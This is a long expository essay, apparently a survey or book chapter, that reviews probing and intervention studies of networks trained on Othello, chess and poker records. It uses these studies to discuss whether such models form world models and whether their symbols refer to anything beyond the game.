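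The basic test checked whether the network's most probable next move was legal after each move in games it had not trained on. The network trained on random games predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the championship network 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The amount of data probably explains most of the gap between the two trained networks. When Yuan and Søgaard later trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on only 20,000 games of each kind, it made more illegal moves with the random games (26.8%) than with the championship games (17.7%).

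Li and colleagues also checked whether the network had memorised games. They generated a new training set that left out every game beginning with one of the opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on this set still had an error rate of just 0.02%. Some positions that follow the missing opening can also arise from other openings. For example, d3 c3 c4 and c4 c3 d3 lead to the same position. But a network could only benefit from this overlap by treating different move sequences alike.

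### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of the three options and picks the option with the highest sum. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of squares, only a little better than the 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer of processing, did far better on the trained networks. Their lowest error rates were 1.7% for the network trained on random games, 9.4% for the championship network and 25.4% for an untrained one.

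The untrained network is an important control because the moves determine the position. A powerful enough probe could compute the board from any activations that preserved the moves, even if the network had done nothing with them. Chawla and colleagues define a world model as an internal representation that is sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process behind the data. Taken literally, this definition would include a copy of an Othello game's moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same worry about the nonlinear probes, that the probe may have computed the board instead of the network. The poor results with the untrained network make this less likely, but they don't rule out that the network did part of the computation and the probe did the rest.

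Probes also can't show whether a network uses the information they detect. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the activations in small steps until the probe's output was a board with one square changed. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the legal moves missing from that list plus the illegal moves on it. Over 1,000 positions that can occur in play, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unedited. Over 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

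The researchers had to repeat the edit in several layers. In one example, they changed a disc's colour in one layer, but the next layer changed it back because that layer could still use information from the earlier moves.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that networks trained to predict sequences learn only surface statistics, which Li and colleagues describe as a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process behind the data. Correlations from real games would not cover a board that no game can reach.

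### Mine and yours

The need for nonlinear probes was puzzling because many researchers expect networks to store features in a form that a weighted sum can read. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) resolved this by training linear probes on Li and colleagues' network for random games with different labels. Instead of classifying discs as black or white, the probes classified them as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The best linear accuracy rose from 75.0% with the black and white labels to 99.6% with the new ones, above the nonlinear probes' 98.7%.

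A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is.

| Disc | To move | m | t | Weighted sum am + bt + k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | a + b + k |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | −a − b + k |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −a + b + k |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | a − b + k |

A linear probe for black discs would need weights a, b and k that make both of the top sums larger than both of the bottom ones. No weights can do this, because the top two sums add up to 2k and so do the bottom two. A disc's colour is the product m × t, which only a nonlinear probe can compute. The nonlinear probes had therefore computed part of the answer themselves, but only the easy step of converting "mine" and "yours" into colours. The network had already computed which discs belonged to the same player.

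This discovery also simplified the interventions. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations in each layer. This edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, with an average of 0.02 errors. Because such a simple edit works, it is harder to argue that the editing method itself produced the effect.

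Interventions were still necessary, because a network can encode the board without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compared Othello networks of different sizes and found that linear probes worked about as well on a one-layer network as on the first layer of larger ones. But editing the encoded board changed the network's choice of moves to fit the edited board only in a four-layer network, not in the one-layer network.

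### Whose description of the board?

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls the network's perspective egocentric. The word could mislead, because the network predicts both players' moves and does not play for either side. The researchers use "mine" for a disc that belongs to whoever moves next.

Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" suits the task better than labelling them black and white because the rules of Othello treat the players alike. If someone swapped the colour of every disc and gave the turn to the other player, the same continuations would be legal. With "mine" and "yours", the network needs only one rule, that a move is legal if it traps some of your discs between mine, rather than a version for each player.

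Nanda and colleagues took this as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Researchers who used linear probes to look only for black and white had concluded that there was no simple encoding of the board. Nanda and colleagues also give the example of a network that computes gravity. Newton's law of gravitation uses the square of the distance between two objects, so the network might contain a neuron for the squared distance. A researcher would call this representation linear when looking for the squared distance, but nonlinear when looking for the distance itself.

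The network encodes a disc by what it can do for the next player rather than directly by its colour, which is the most visible fact about a disc on a wooden board. In the debate over reference, someone who identifies a disc with its functional role would expect this. But the network's states could still be about discs, because human players can also think of discs as "mine" and "yours".

### How the network arrives at the board

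Full squares are easy to identify because, apart from the four central squares, a square is full exactly when its name has appeared in the record. Nanda and colleagues found that the network copies this information forward almost at once, and that a probe partway through the first layer could tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy. The network takes longer to work out the discs' colours, because a single move can turn over discs on the far side of the board.

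After every move, the network has to compute the position again from the record of moves, whereas the crow in Li's parable keeps one board and updates it. Updating the board one move at a time would take the network about as many layers as a game has moves, up to 60, and it has only eight. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network encodes which discs the latest move turned over, but they could not fully explain how it combines this with everything else.

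*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that the network first works out the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that the legal moves sometimes came first from about move 30, and more often towards the end of the game. They compared the earliest layer in which their probes had all 64 squares right with the earliest in which the network's top moves were all legal. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make the moves legal.

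The probes also became less accurate near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network doesn't fully compute the board because it has learned a shortcut, or uses a shortcut because it computes the board poorly. A shortcut is plausible, since few squares are still empty by then and each is increasingly likely to be a legal move. But the network still makes at least some use of the board, because edits in the second half of the game worked, with 0.112 errors on average compared with 1.988 without them.

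This decline is what one would expect if training preserves information about colour only because it helps to predict moves, since colour becomes less useful as the board fills up. The network's encoding looks more like a record of what the next moves depend on than a complete picture of the position.

### "Unsupervised grounding"

Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that didn't depend on trained probes. They used GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, with up to about seven billion parameters. They trained each model on Othello both from scratch and after it had learned from ordinary text. When trained on all the random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Previous training on text often made learning harder. After 2,000 random games, GPT-2 made illegal moves 49.2% of the time if it had started from scratch and 74.4% if it had learned from text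 first.

In their abstract, they report that all the models reach up to 99% accuracy in "*unsupervised* grounding", which they explain as a model's ability to identify the right positions on a board without training that links its moves to another medium, such as pictures. They present it as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's claims and to the symbol grounding problem.

The experiment itself compared pairs of models. Yuan and Søgaard gave both models the same games and recorded the activations in their final layers. If F₁ and F₂ are these two sets of activations, the aim was to find a matrix W that turns one into the other as closely as possible:

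W* = argmin ‖WF₁ − F₂‖

The supervised version uses information about which activations in the two models belong to the same point in the same game. The unsupervised version has to find the match without this information. A second network classifies each set of activations by the model it came from, and the method adjusts W until this classification fails. Researchers originally developed this technique to match words in different languages without a dictionary. The score is the average cosine similarity between the matched activations, which is 100% when they point in the same direction and 0% when they are at right angles.

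The paper's unsupervised scores for seven pairs of models range from 72.6% to 97.2%, so none reaches 99%. These scores are cosine similarities, which don't measure the share of board positions that a model identifies correctly. Models can also score high without playing Othello well. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and BART and Mistral, whose score with random games was the highest of all, still made illegal moves about a third of the time.

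This does not seem to be grounding, because neither side of the comparison contains a board, a picture of one, or anything else that a model trained on move records lacks. Suppose Harnad's learner got a second Chinese dictionary and matched its entries with those in the first. The learner would know that the dictionaries agree, but still wouldn't know what any of the words meant. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, the method connects one representation to another.

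The results are still useful because they suggest that the structure in the activations comes from the games rather than from one network's design. If one model had some independent connection to boards, aligning its states with those of a model trained on moves might also extend that connection to the second model. But the grounding would then come from the first model's connection to boards, not from the alignment.

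### Does the board guide new learning?

A probe tests what a network's activations contain. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues instead tested how a network learns a new task from a few examples. Many rules can fit such examples, and the rules that a learner tends to choose make up its inductive bias. If a network has learned to rely on board positions in Othello, it should treat two game records alike in a new task whenever they lead to the same board.

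Their inductive-bias probe works as follows:

1. Give every board a label, 0 or 1, by tossing a coin.
2. Train the network briefly on 100 game records with the labels of the boards they lead to.
3. Ask it to label records it has not trained on.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the same original network each time.

There is no single correct way to label a new board, so accuracy isn't the point. The test looks for patterns over many rounds. Write φ(x) for the board that record x leads to and m(x) for the network's label in a given round. The two scores are based on

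R-IB = P(m(x) = m(y) | φ(x) = φ(y))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(y) | φ(x) ≠ φ(y))

R-IB measures whether the network respects the state, meaning that it gives the same label to records that lead to the same board. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states, meaning that it doesn't consistently give different boards the same label. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative model scores 0. A network needs to do well on both, since it could get a perfect R-IB by giving every record the same label.

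They also had to prevent a network from doing well just by comparing lists of moves. In an ordinary sample of games, two records that lead to the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order. They therefore used 210 openings that all consist of the same ten moves in different orders.

The table gives their Othello results for five kinds of network, before and after training to predict the next move.

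| Network | R-IB untrained | R-IB trained | D-IB untrained | D-IB trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

After training on moves, the transformer, the kind of network used in the original Othello experiment, was worse at telling boards apart, and its R-IB had barely changed. The other networks also became worse at telling boards apart, but better at treating records of the same board alike. Yet between 99.2% and 99.9% of the trained networks' top next moves were legal.

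Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves, so they split the D-IB scores by whether two different boards had the same legal next moves. The transformer scored 0.458 when the moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. All the other networks also scored lower when the moves were the same. Networks trained to output the board itself often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one.

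Labeling boards by coin toss may make the networks look worse than they are. Two boards that differ in a single disc get unrelated labels, but a network that encodes the board square by square will have very similar activations for both. After a few examples, it may well give them the same label even if its encoding is perfect. Boards with the same legal moves may also tend to look more alike, which could account for some of the gap. Similarity between boards doesn't explain why the R-IB scores are so far from 1, since two records of the same board should always get the same label.

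The paper's appendix reports more encouraging results on three further tasks, where the labels depended on the discs in a simple way, such as whether Black or White had more of them. Training on moves improved the accuracy of all five networks on all three tasks, and the transformer's accuracy at identifying who had more discs rose from 75.4% to 95.6%. Nobody can work that out from the legal next moves alone, so the networks must have kept some information that helps determine the discs' colours.

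The results of Vafa and colleagues therefore challenge an inference people often draw from the earlier experiments, that the network has a general model of Othello that it will apply to any question about the game. They don't refute the experiments themselves, which showed that the board is present in the activations and affects the next move.

### Chess positions from move records

In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the opening moves of 10,000 real chess games and asked it to write down the resulting position. They divided the games into groups and cut each group off after a different number of moves, from 5 to 50.

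To score a position GPT-4o had written down, the researchers played a sequence of four random legal moves from it and checked whether the same moves were legal from the true position. They chose this test over counting wrong squares because a board with a missing king can be more than 98% correct and still make no sense as a chess position. The test resembles Myhill and Nerode's idea of comparing histories by their continuations. The average share of sequences that passed was about 0.6 for the shortest games and fell to 0.015 for the longest.

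Even so, GPT-4o's probability of producing a legal next move stayed near one, so here, too, a model could continue games legally without being able to reconstruct the whole position. Harang and colleagues point out that a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost track of the position, since it may just have trouble writing it in the required format, and that the wording of the request also affects the answer. GPT-4o is far behind today's models, so we can't infer much from its scores about what current chatbots can do.

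Walker and Lyons trained their own networks for the task in 2026, using 10 million human games from the website Lichess. During training, they gave the networks the correct state after every move. They counted an answer as correct only if all 75 labels were right. Because the networks were trained on the correct states, the results show how well networks can learn to compute the state, but not whether a network would develop an encoding of the board just by predicting moves.

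Walker and Lyons compared four kinds of network in four sizes. On new human games, the largest networks were right after 99.95% to 99.99% of moves. On games of random legal moves, cut to the same lengths as the human games, the scores were 96.60% to 99.03%. On complete random games, which average about 328 single moves compared with 69 in the human games, the scores fell to between 61.19% and 81.13%. The best network got through only 10.83% of the complete random games without a mistake.

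The networks had partly learned what positions in human games look like, in addition to how the pieces move. Unfamiliar moves can't explain the drop, because every move in the random games also appeared in the training data. Some of the mistakes in the longest games may also be errors in the move counters, which reach numbers rare in human play.

If a piece's meaning is its role under the rules, the random games are the better test. A knight moves the same way in sensible and absurd games, so a network that loses track of it in absurd games has not fully learned its role. Neither the 81% nor the 99.99% score helps determine whether the network's states refer to anything outside chess. Walker and Lyons warn against presenting high scores as evidence of a general ability to model the world, because chess is deterministic and nothing in it is hidden.

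### Communicative intent

Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of communicative intent. A program chose the moves in the random Othello games, so the games contain no such intents, and even a perfect probe could not show that the network had recovered any.

The players in the championship games planned their moves, and Li and colleagues found signs that the network trained on those games had picked up something from these plans. They edited each square in turn and measured how much this changed the probability of the network's preferred move. In the network trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many others mattered too, as they would to a strong player. But the players' plans were not meant to communicate anything, and the researchers had no record of the players' thoughts to compare with the network's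 activations.

The Othello results bear on Bender and Koller's claim that it would be unfair to ask a model trained only on Java code to run a program. An Othello record is a little like a program, in that each move is an instruction to place a disc and turn others over, and the board is the result of carrying them out. The network learned to compute most of that result without ever receiving a board.

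The Othello network could learn what a move does because the result affects the rest of the record. A disc that changes colour changes which moves can follow. What a Java program does when it runs often has no effect on whether its next line is well formed, so the text gives a learner less evidence of what the code does. The Othello experiments therefore refute the claim that training on form can never reveal what instructions do, but they support a more limited conclusion, that a network can learn about results that affect the form of the later text. Bender and Koller could call this deep syntax, and whether it amounts to meaning depends on one's view of what a board position is.

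### What would change if the discs stood for something?

Every result in these experiments would be the same if Othello discs stood for something outside the game, as the numbers in the ice cream sellers' log do, provided the game records didn't change.

The researchers determined the correct answers by applying the rules to the recorded moves, without ever looking at a board. If a scorekeeper at a championship had written down a wrong but legal move, a probe that somehow matched the real board instead of the record would have been marked wrong. A network therefore could not get credit for being right about anything beyond the record.

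Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues shows that this also happens outside games. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the results implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. If astronomers had recorded the same numbers through telescopes, the numbers would have referred to real objects, but the network would have made the same predictions and mistakes.

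An outside referent can affect such experiments only by changing the records. Suppose a gust of wind sometimes turned over a disc during a game, and the players carried on from the new position. Later moves would depend on the wind, and nobody could work out its effect from the rules and the earlier moves alone. A network that inferred from the later moves which disc had turned over would predict the rest of the game better than one that didn't, and researchers who had filmed the board could check the inference.

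## Hidden cards, player skill and board pictures

A face-down card can affect a game much as that gust of wind can. A list of Othello moves doesn't include hidden cards, the strength of the players or pictures of the board. Each of these might seem to give a model something outside the game to refer to.

### A model trained on poker

In Texas Hold'em poker, each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards are dealt face up. Players bet between deals, and the best five-card hand among those who haven't folded wins. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained an 87-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture on more than two million six-player hands, all played by a program. Its simulated players bet according to their estimated chances of winning, and each had its own random settings, such as how often to bluff.

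The records follow a format that Kim (2023) introduced in *Recording and Describing Poker Hands*. The format lists the bets and each player's private cards as they are dealt, with question marks for any cards that nobody recorded. So whether a card is hidden from a model depends on whether the record's author knew it and wrote it down.

One of Kim's examples is a real hand from the 2019 World Series of Poker, in a variant where each player gets five private cards. Two of the four players folded early, and the record has only question marks for their cards. It lists 14 other cards, which leaves 38 unknown, so the record fits about 119 billion possible combinations of the two missing hands.

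Kamel and colleagues removed some tokens from each record and trained the model to supply them at the end. They then trained probes to identify a player's hand rank, such as a pair or three of a kind, from the model's activations. Linear probes were right about 80% of the time and nonlinear probes about 98%. The data contained too few straights and flushes to test those ranks.

The researchers used another probe to test whether the model encoded a player's equity, or probability of winning. They masked all private cards except the first player's. The nonlinear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with equity estimates from simulations, so they explained about 35% of the variation in those estimates.

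A hand's rank depends on at most seven cards, all listed in the record. Both kinds of information were easiest to read in the earliest layers, where the activations are still close to the input. The nonlinear probe may therefore have done some of the classification itself. Li and colleagues checked for this in Othello using an untrained network, but Kamel and colleagues report no such comparison.

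### The probability of a hidden state

Kamel and colleagues also give a general account of what a model needs in order to predict a game with hidden cards. Let h be the history so far, z the hidden state and x the next token. Then

p(x | h) = Σ_z p(x | z, h) p(z | h)

The probability of the next token is a weighted average of its probabilities under each possible hidden state. The weights are p(z | h), the probability of each hidden state given the history. In Othello, all the weight is on one board, while in poker it is usually spread over many deals.

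Kuhn poker, a game with only three cards, is small enough to work through. The cards are numbered 1 to 3, two players get one each, and the higher card wins. Suppose Ann holds the 2, so Ben is equally likely to have the 1 or the 3. Ben always bets with the 3 and bluffs with the 1 a third of the time. If Ben bets, the probability that he has the 3 is

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4

Ann's remaining uncertainty is about 0.81 bits, whereas the entropy of an Othello position given the moves is zero.

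Given Ben's habits, the record determines the probability of 3/4 but not which card he has. The record up to this point is the same whether he has the 3 or is bluffing, and so is p(z | h). A network that has only this record will have the same activations in both cases, so no probe can tell them apart. A probe does best by always answering "3", which will be right three times out of four.

However, a hidden card allows a kind of error that Othello does not. An Othello network that encodes the wrong colour for a disc has miscalculated, but a poker network can calculate perfectly, settle on the 3 as the most likely card, and still be wrong because Ben was bluffing. The card also helps cause the record, since Ben bets more often with a 3. A state that tracks p(z | h) therefore meets the first of Coelho Mollo and Millière's requirements by carrying information about the card, much as smoke does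 about fire.

A model can sometimes predict the next token with less information than p(z | h) contains, although Kamel and colleagues say it must carry at least that much. If two hidden states lead to the same predictions, a model can treat them as one, just as an Othello model can ignore the colours on a full board. For example, if Ben would bet the same with the two of clubs as with the two of diamonds, a model could predict his bets without distinguishing the two cards.

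### Did anyone probe for the cards?

Kamel and colleagues did not probe for z. Hand rank follows from a player's own cards and the shared ones. Equity estimates of this kind usually come from dealing the unseen cards at random many times and counting the wins, so a person could also calculate them from the visible cards. Neither result shows that the model had inferred anything about an opponent's cards.

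The paper's appendix describes a more direct test. In poker, a range is the set of hands an opponent might hold. The appendix proposes to probe the model for ranges, then edit them to see whether the predicted bets change. The paper reports no results from either experiment, and its conclusion leaves extracting the model's beliefs about hidden states to future work. The theory implies that the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the numbers in p(z | h). If the model stored those numbers directly, a linear probe should be able to read a player's chance of winning, but the equity result came from a nonlinear probe.

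In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) probed three language models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, for an opponent's card. The models played a larger version of Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. Linear probes trained on the opponent's real card did better than guessing and better than the answers the models gave when asked about it.

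The evidence that the models used this information was weaker. When Sobotka and colleagues edited gpt-oss's activations towards a stronger opposing card, its betting moved closer to how it bet against such a card only about half the time, as expected by chance. The models also became worse at revising their estimates. By the third turn, the correlation between their revisions and those required by probability theory was less than half its initial value.

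Researchers can also train a network on the hidden facts directly. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces. One of its networks learned to estimate p(z | h) from positions labelled with the true ranks of the opponent's pieces. During play, this network receives only what a player would know, so it too can calculate correctly and still be wrong about a piece.

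A hidden card is nevertheless a 3 only within the game. It beats a 2 only because the rules say so, and people could play Kuhn poker just as well with numbered slips in sealed envelopes. The hands Kamel and colleagues used had no physical cards, only numbers that a program drew at random. A hidden card does affect the betting, unlike the ice cream sellers' street corners, which exist outside their game but have no effect on which claims are legal. Hiding part of the state therefore gives a model something to be wrong about, but it doesn't give the model's symbols a referent outside the game.

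The simulated players' settings were hidden too, and the rules of poker don't determine how often a player bluffs. Kamel and colleagues didn't probe for these settings, but an earlier chess study probed for a similar fact about real players.

### How strong are the players?

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small models on 16 million human games from Lichess. The models received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. A linear probe on the larger, 16-layer model identified the contents of 99.6% of squares.

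Karvonen also looked for the players' Elo ratings, which Lichess stores with each game but the models never received. A rating is a number that goes up when a player wins and down when they lose. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) gives the normal range as about 500 for beginners to 3000 for the best professionals. In the standard formula, a player with rating R_A who meets one with rating R_B has an expected score of

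E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2.

The first probe estimated White's rating from the model's activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. The untrained network's error was this low partly because most of the games involved players rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle was rarely far off. Karvonen therefore tested whether a probe could tell players below 1550 from those above 2050, which is an easier task but gives a more informative result. By the formula, someone rated 2050 should score about 95% against someone rated 1550. The probe was right 90.5% of the time with the trained model and 69.3% with an untrained one.

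The correct answers here were players' ratings, which summarize the results of their other games. Unlike the correct boards in the Othello experiments, ratings can't be calculated from the moves of the game being played. Karvonen's model therefore got credit for a fact missing from its input.

### What the moves show about strength

In any given position, the rules allow a beginner and a grandmaster the same moves, but they don't determine who will find the good ones. If all games consisted of random legal moves, as most of the Othello training games did, no one could infer a player's skill from the record.

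In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) use Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves from a position and the players' ratings, to show how strength affects choices. They selected more than a million positions in which the network predicts a blunder for low-rated players and the best move for high-rated ones. On these same positions, with only the ratings changed, its top prediction was the best move 14.4% of the time for ratings below 1200 and 89.4% for ratings from 1800 to 1999.

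If stronger players are more likely to choose a certain move, then seeing that move makes it more likely that the player is strong, just as Ben's bet makes it more likely that he has the 3. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) describes earlier methods that estimate strength from how far a player's moves deviate from the best ones. But a beginner can stumble on a brilliant move and a grandmaster can blunder, so moves are evidence of strength but don't prove it.

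A single game provides limited evidence of a player's skill. *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM* (2024) notes that the usual rating systems often need many games to rate a player accurately, and that even people who know chess well find it hard to guess a rating from one game. Its estimates, based on 1.2 million Lichess games, improved when the network also received the time left on the players' clocks. A list of moves therefore omits some of the evidence that a spectator would have.

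### The player or the play?

Karvonen's model may have encoded how well someone had played so far rather than how strong a player they were. The two usually go together, and either would help predict the next move, but they differ when a grandmaster plays carelessly or when no player chose the moves.

In a test resembling the second case, Karvonen had a program start each of 4,000 games with 20 random moves, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of the games as the work of weak players. The model's state was wrong if it is about the player, since no weak player had chosen those moves, but right if it is about the quality of play, because random moves are nearly always bad. The experiment doesn't determine which description is better.

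Whatever the state is about, the model uses it. Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a "skill vector". He then had the model play Stockfish, a chess program, at its lowest level:

| Start of the game | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
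|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The percentages are win rates for the 16-layer model, counting a draw as half a win. After a random start, the model seems to have continued the game as a weak player would, although it could play better. Jiao and colleagues found something similar in Maia-2. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to a piece, were about 96% accurate on average, whatever rating Maia-2 was given. The researchers raised Maia-2's share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8% by retraining only its last layer. Maia-2 had therefore encoded much of what it needed to choose better moves, even when it predicted blunders.

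A player's strength is closer to an outside referent than a hidden card is. Chess strength couldn't exist without chess, but the rules don't determine how strong a player is. That depends on memory, practice and talent, and it would be the same if no one had recorded this game. The causal chain also leads back to a person, who chose the moves in the training data.

But the model's only information about that person comes from the moves. If a strong and a weak player produced the same game, it would encode the same estimate for both. Like Ann, it can have a well-founded estimate that is wrong. Someone who thinks the estimate refers to the player can accept this, because people also judge strangers by what they do, and we still take those judgements to be about the strangers.

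The skill probe's success shows that a model trained on chess moves can pick up a fact about the people who made them. This supports the argument that ordinary text contains traces of its writers' lives, but it doesn't show that an encoded chess position refers to anything outside chess. The same model encodes both player skill and board position, and each has to be assessed separately.

### Othello with pictures

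Harnad proposed grounding symbols in the senses, so an obvious next step is to give a model pictures of the board. Chen and colleagues did this with VisOthello, which they trained on both moves and pictures. They took 25,657 human games from the website eOthello and generated a picture of the board for each step, about 1.56 million in all. For each prediction, the model received only the earlier moves and the pictures up to the current position.

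They compared VisOthello with BERT, a language model that received only moves, and ResNet-18, an image network that received only a picture of the current board. The table gives results for models trained from scratch. "Legal" is how often the predicted move was legal, and "exact" is how often it was the move the player made.

| Model | Legal, 1,000 games | Legal, 20,000 games | Exact, 1,000 games | Exact, 20,000 games |
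|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only (BERT) | 89.5% | 92.9% | 20.5% | 39.3% |
| Picture only (ResNet-18) | 62.4% | 87.2% | 10.9% | 21.3% |
| Both (VisOthello) | 91.3% | 93.8% | 27.2% | 36.7% |

VisOthello made slightly fewer illegal moves than BERT. It was clearly better at predicting the players' exact moves after training on 1,000 games, but worse after 20,000. Linear probes also recovered the board more accurately from VisOthello, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 77.55 compared with 62.28. This is not surprising, because VisOthello's input includes pictures of the board. Probes on its early layers already scored higher than those on BERT's before it had trained on any games.

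Chen and colleagues conclude that learning from both moves and pictures requires less data, but their comparison favours VisOthello. The part of the model that processes pictures had already trained on all 20,000 or so games, even when the rest trained on only 1,000. When the researchers replaced that part with simpler image processing that had not trained on Othello, the legal-move rate with the full data fell from 94.03% to between 91.80% and 92.43%, no better than BERT's rate with moves alone. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the additional training rather than the pictures.

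To test robustness, Chen and colleagues rotated the games by half a turn, so that d3 became e6, without retraining the models. ResNet-18's legal-move rate fell to between 28% and 35%, while VisOthello's remained between 91% and 93%. They take this as a strength of grounding in more than one medium, but BERT, which had no pictures, stayed between 90% and 93%. A legal Othello game is still legal after half a turn, so the rotation just gave BERT another legal game. The test shows that moves protect a model from a weakness of pictures, which is nearly the opposite of showing that pictures ground the moves.

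They also used what Yuan and Søgaard had called unsupervised grounding, a technique for finding a mapping between two models' activations. The similarity between VisOthello and ResNet-18 rose with training, from 23.04% to 57.79%. But BERT and a GPT-2-style Othello model scored 90.38% before either had trained on any games, and 63.29% after 20,000 games. So a high score isn't good evidence that two models have learned the same thing about Othello, let alone that either is grounded.

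### What a generated picture adds

Chen and colleagues' program drew each picture from the recorded moves. Someone who knows the moves, the rules and the drawing style learns nothing more about the game from the picture. If B is the picture and M is the record of moves, then H(B | M) = 0, as it was for the board.

A learner that doesn't yet know the rules can still gain from the pictures, because the program that draws them has to apply the rules. A picture shows which discs a move turned over, which a model trained only on moves would have to infer from later play. A picture of the finished board would also show whether the last move turns discs over, which the legal records leave open. The pictures also show which of the four ways of matching tokens with squares is right, since a disc appears in a particular place after someone plays f5. They therefore give a model more information about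 Othello, but about nothing beyond it. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, the pictures provide sensorimotor grounding, not referential grounding.

Even a learner that knew the rules could benefit, because the pictures save it work. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that the standard measures of information miss such benefits by assuming a learner with unlimited computing power. They trained networks on Lichess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final board and the other with the final board first. The total information is the same in either order:

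H(M) + H(B | M) = H(B) + H(M | B)

Yet the second format was harder for the networks to predict and, by the researchers' measure, they learned more structure from it. Working out the moves from the final board is harder than the routine task of working out the final board from the moves. So presenting the same facts about a game differently can change what a network learns about it.

But redrawing the board from a score sheet cannot correct errors in the sheet. Suppose again that White played c5 at a tournament and the scorekeeper wrote c3. The drawing program will put a white disc on c3, so a model trained on both the pictures and the recorded moves will get data in which the two agree. A photograph of the table would show the disc on c5.

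## What a domain with outside referents would need

Success in a domain can be good evidence of reference to outside things only if something independent of the domain's records could contradict them, as a photograph of the tournament table can contradict the score sheet. Nothing could contradict the records of the random Othello games. This condition amounts to four requirements for a test of reference. Reference itself may be possible without them. Someone who adds 7 and 5 may well be referring to the number 12, although no other answer is possible.

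### The record leaves something open

First, the domain must allow the referent to differ while the record stays the same. If the record determines the referent, a model that tracks the referent perfectly may only have summarized its input, and no experiment can distinguish tracking the referent from summarizing the record.

The record M must leave some uncertainty about the referent Z, so the conditional entropy H(Z | M) must be greater than zero. Othello positions fail this requirement because the moves and the rules together determine the position. A score sheet from a real match meets it at least sometimes, because the scorekeeper may have written c3 by mistake when the player moved elsewhere.

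### The referent leaves a trace

Second, the record must depend causally on the referent. Suppose the two ice cream sellers choose corners at random. Their "5" still names a real corner, but the log would be the same whatever stood there, so a model trained on the log could learn nothing about the corner.

A causal requirement also rules out coincidental matches. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a faraway galaxy. This match would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

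*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out that Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think reference requires direct causal contact with the world. But a long causal chain may preserve little information about the world. Williams notes that people often talk about absent, future or fictional things, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

The first two requirements pull in opposite directions. The record has to reveal something about the referent without revealing everything:

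0 < H(Z | M) < H(Z)

Othello positions don't satisfy the left-hand inequality, and the sellers' corners don't satisfy the right-hand one. The formula covers only correlation, so one still has to check where it comes from.

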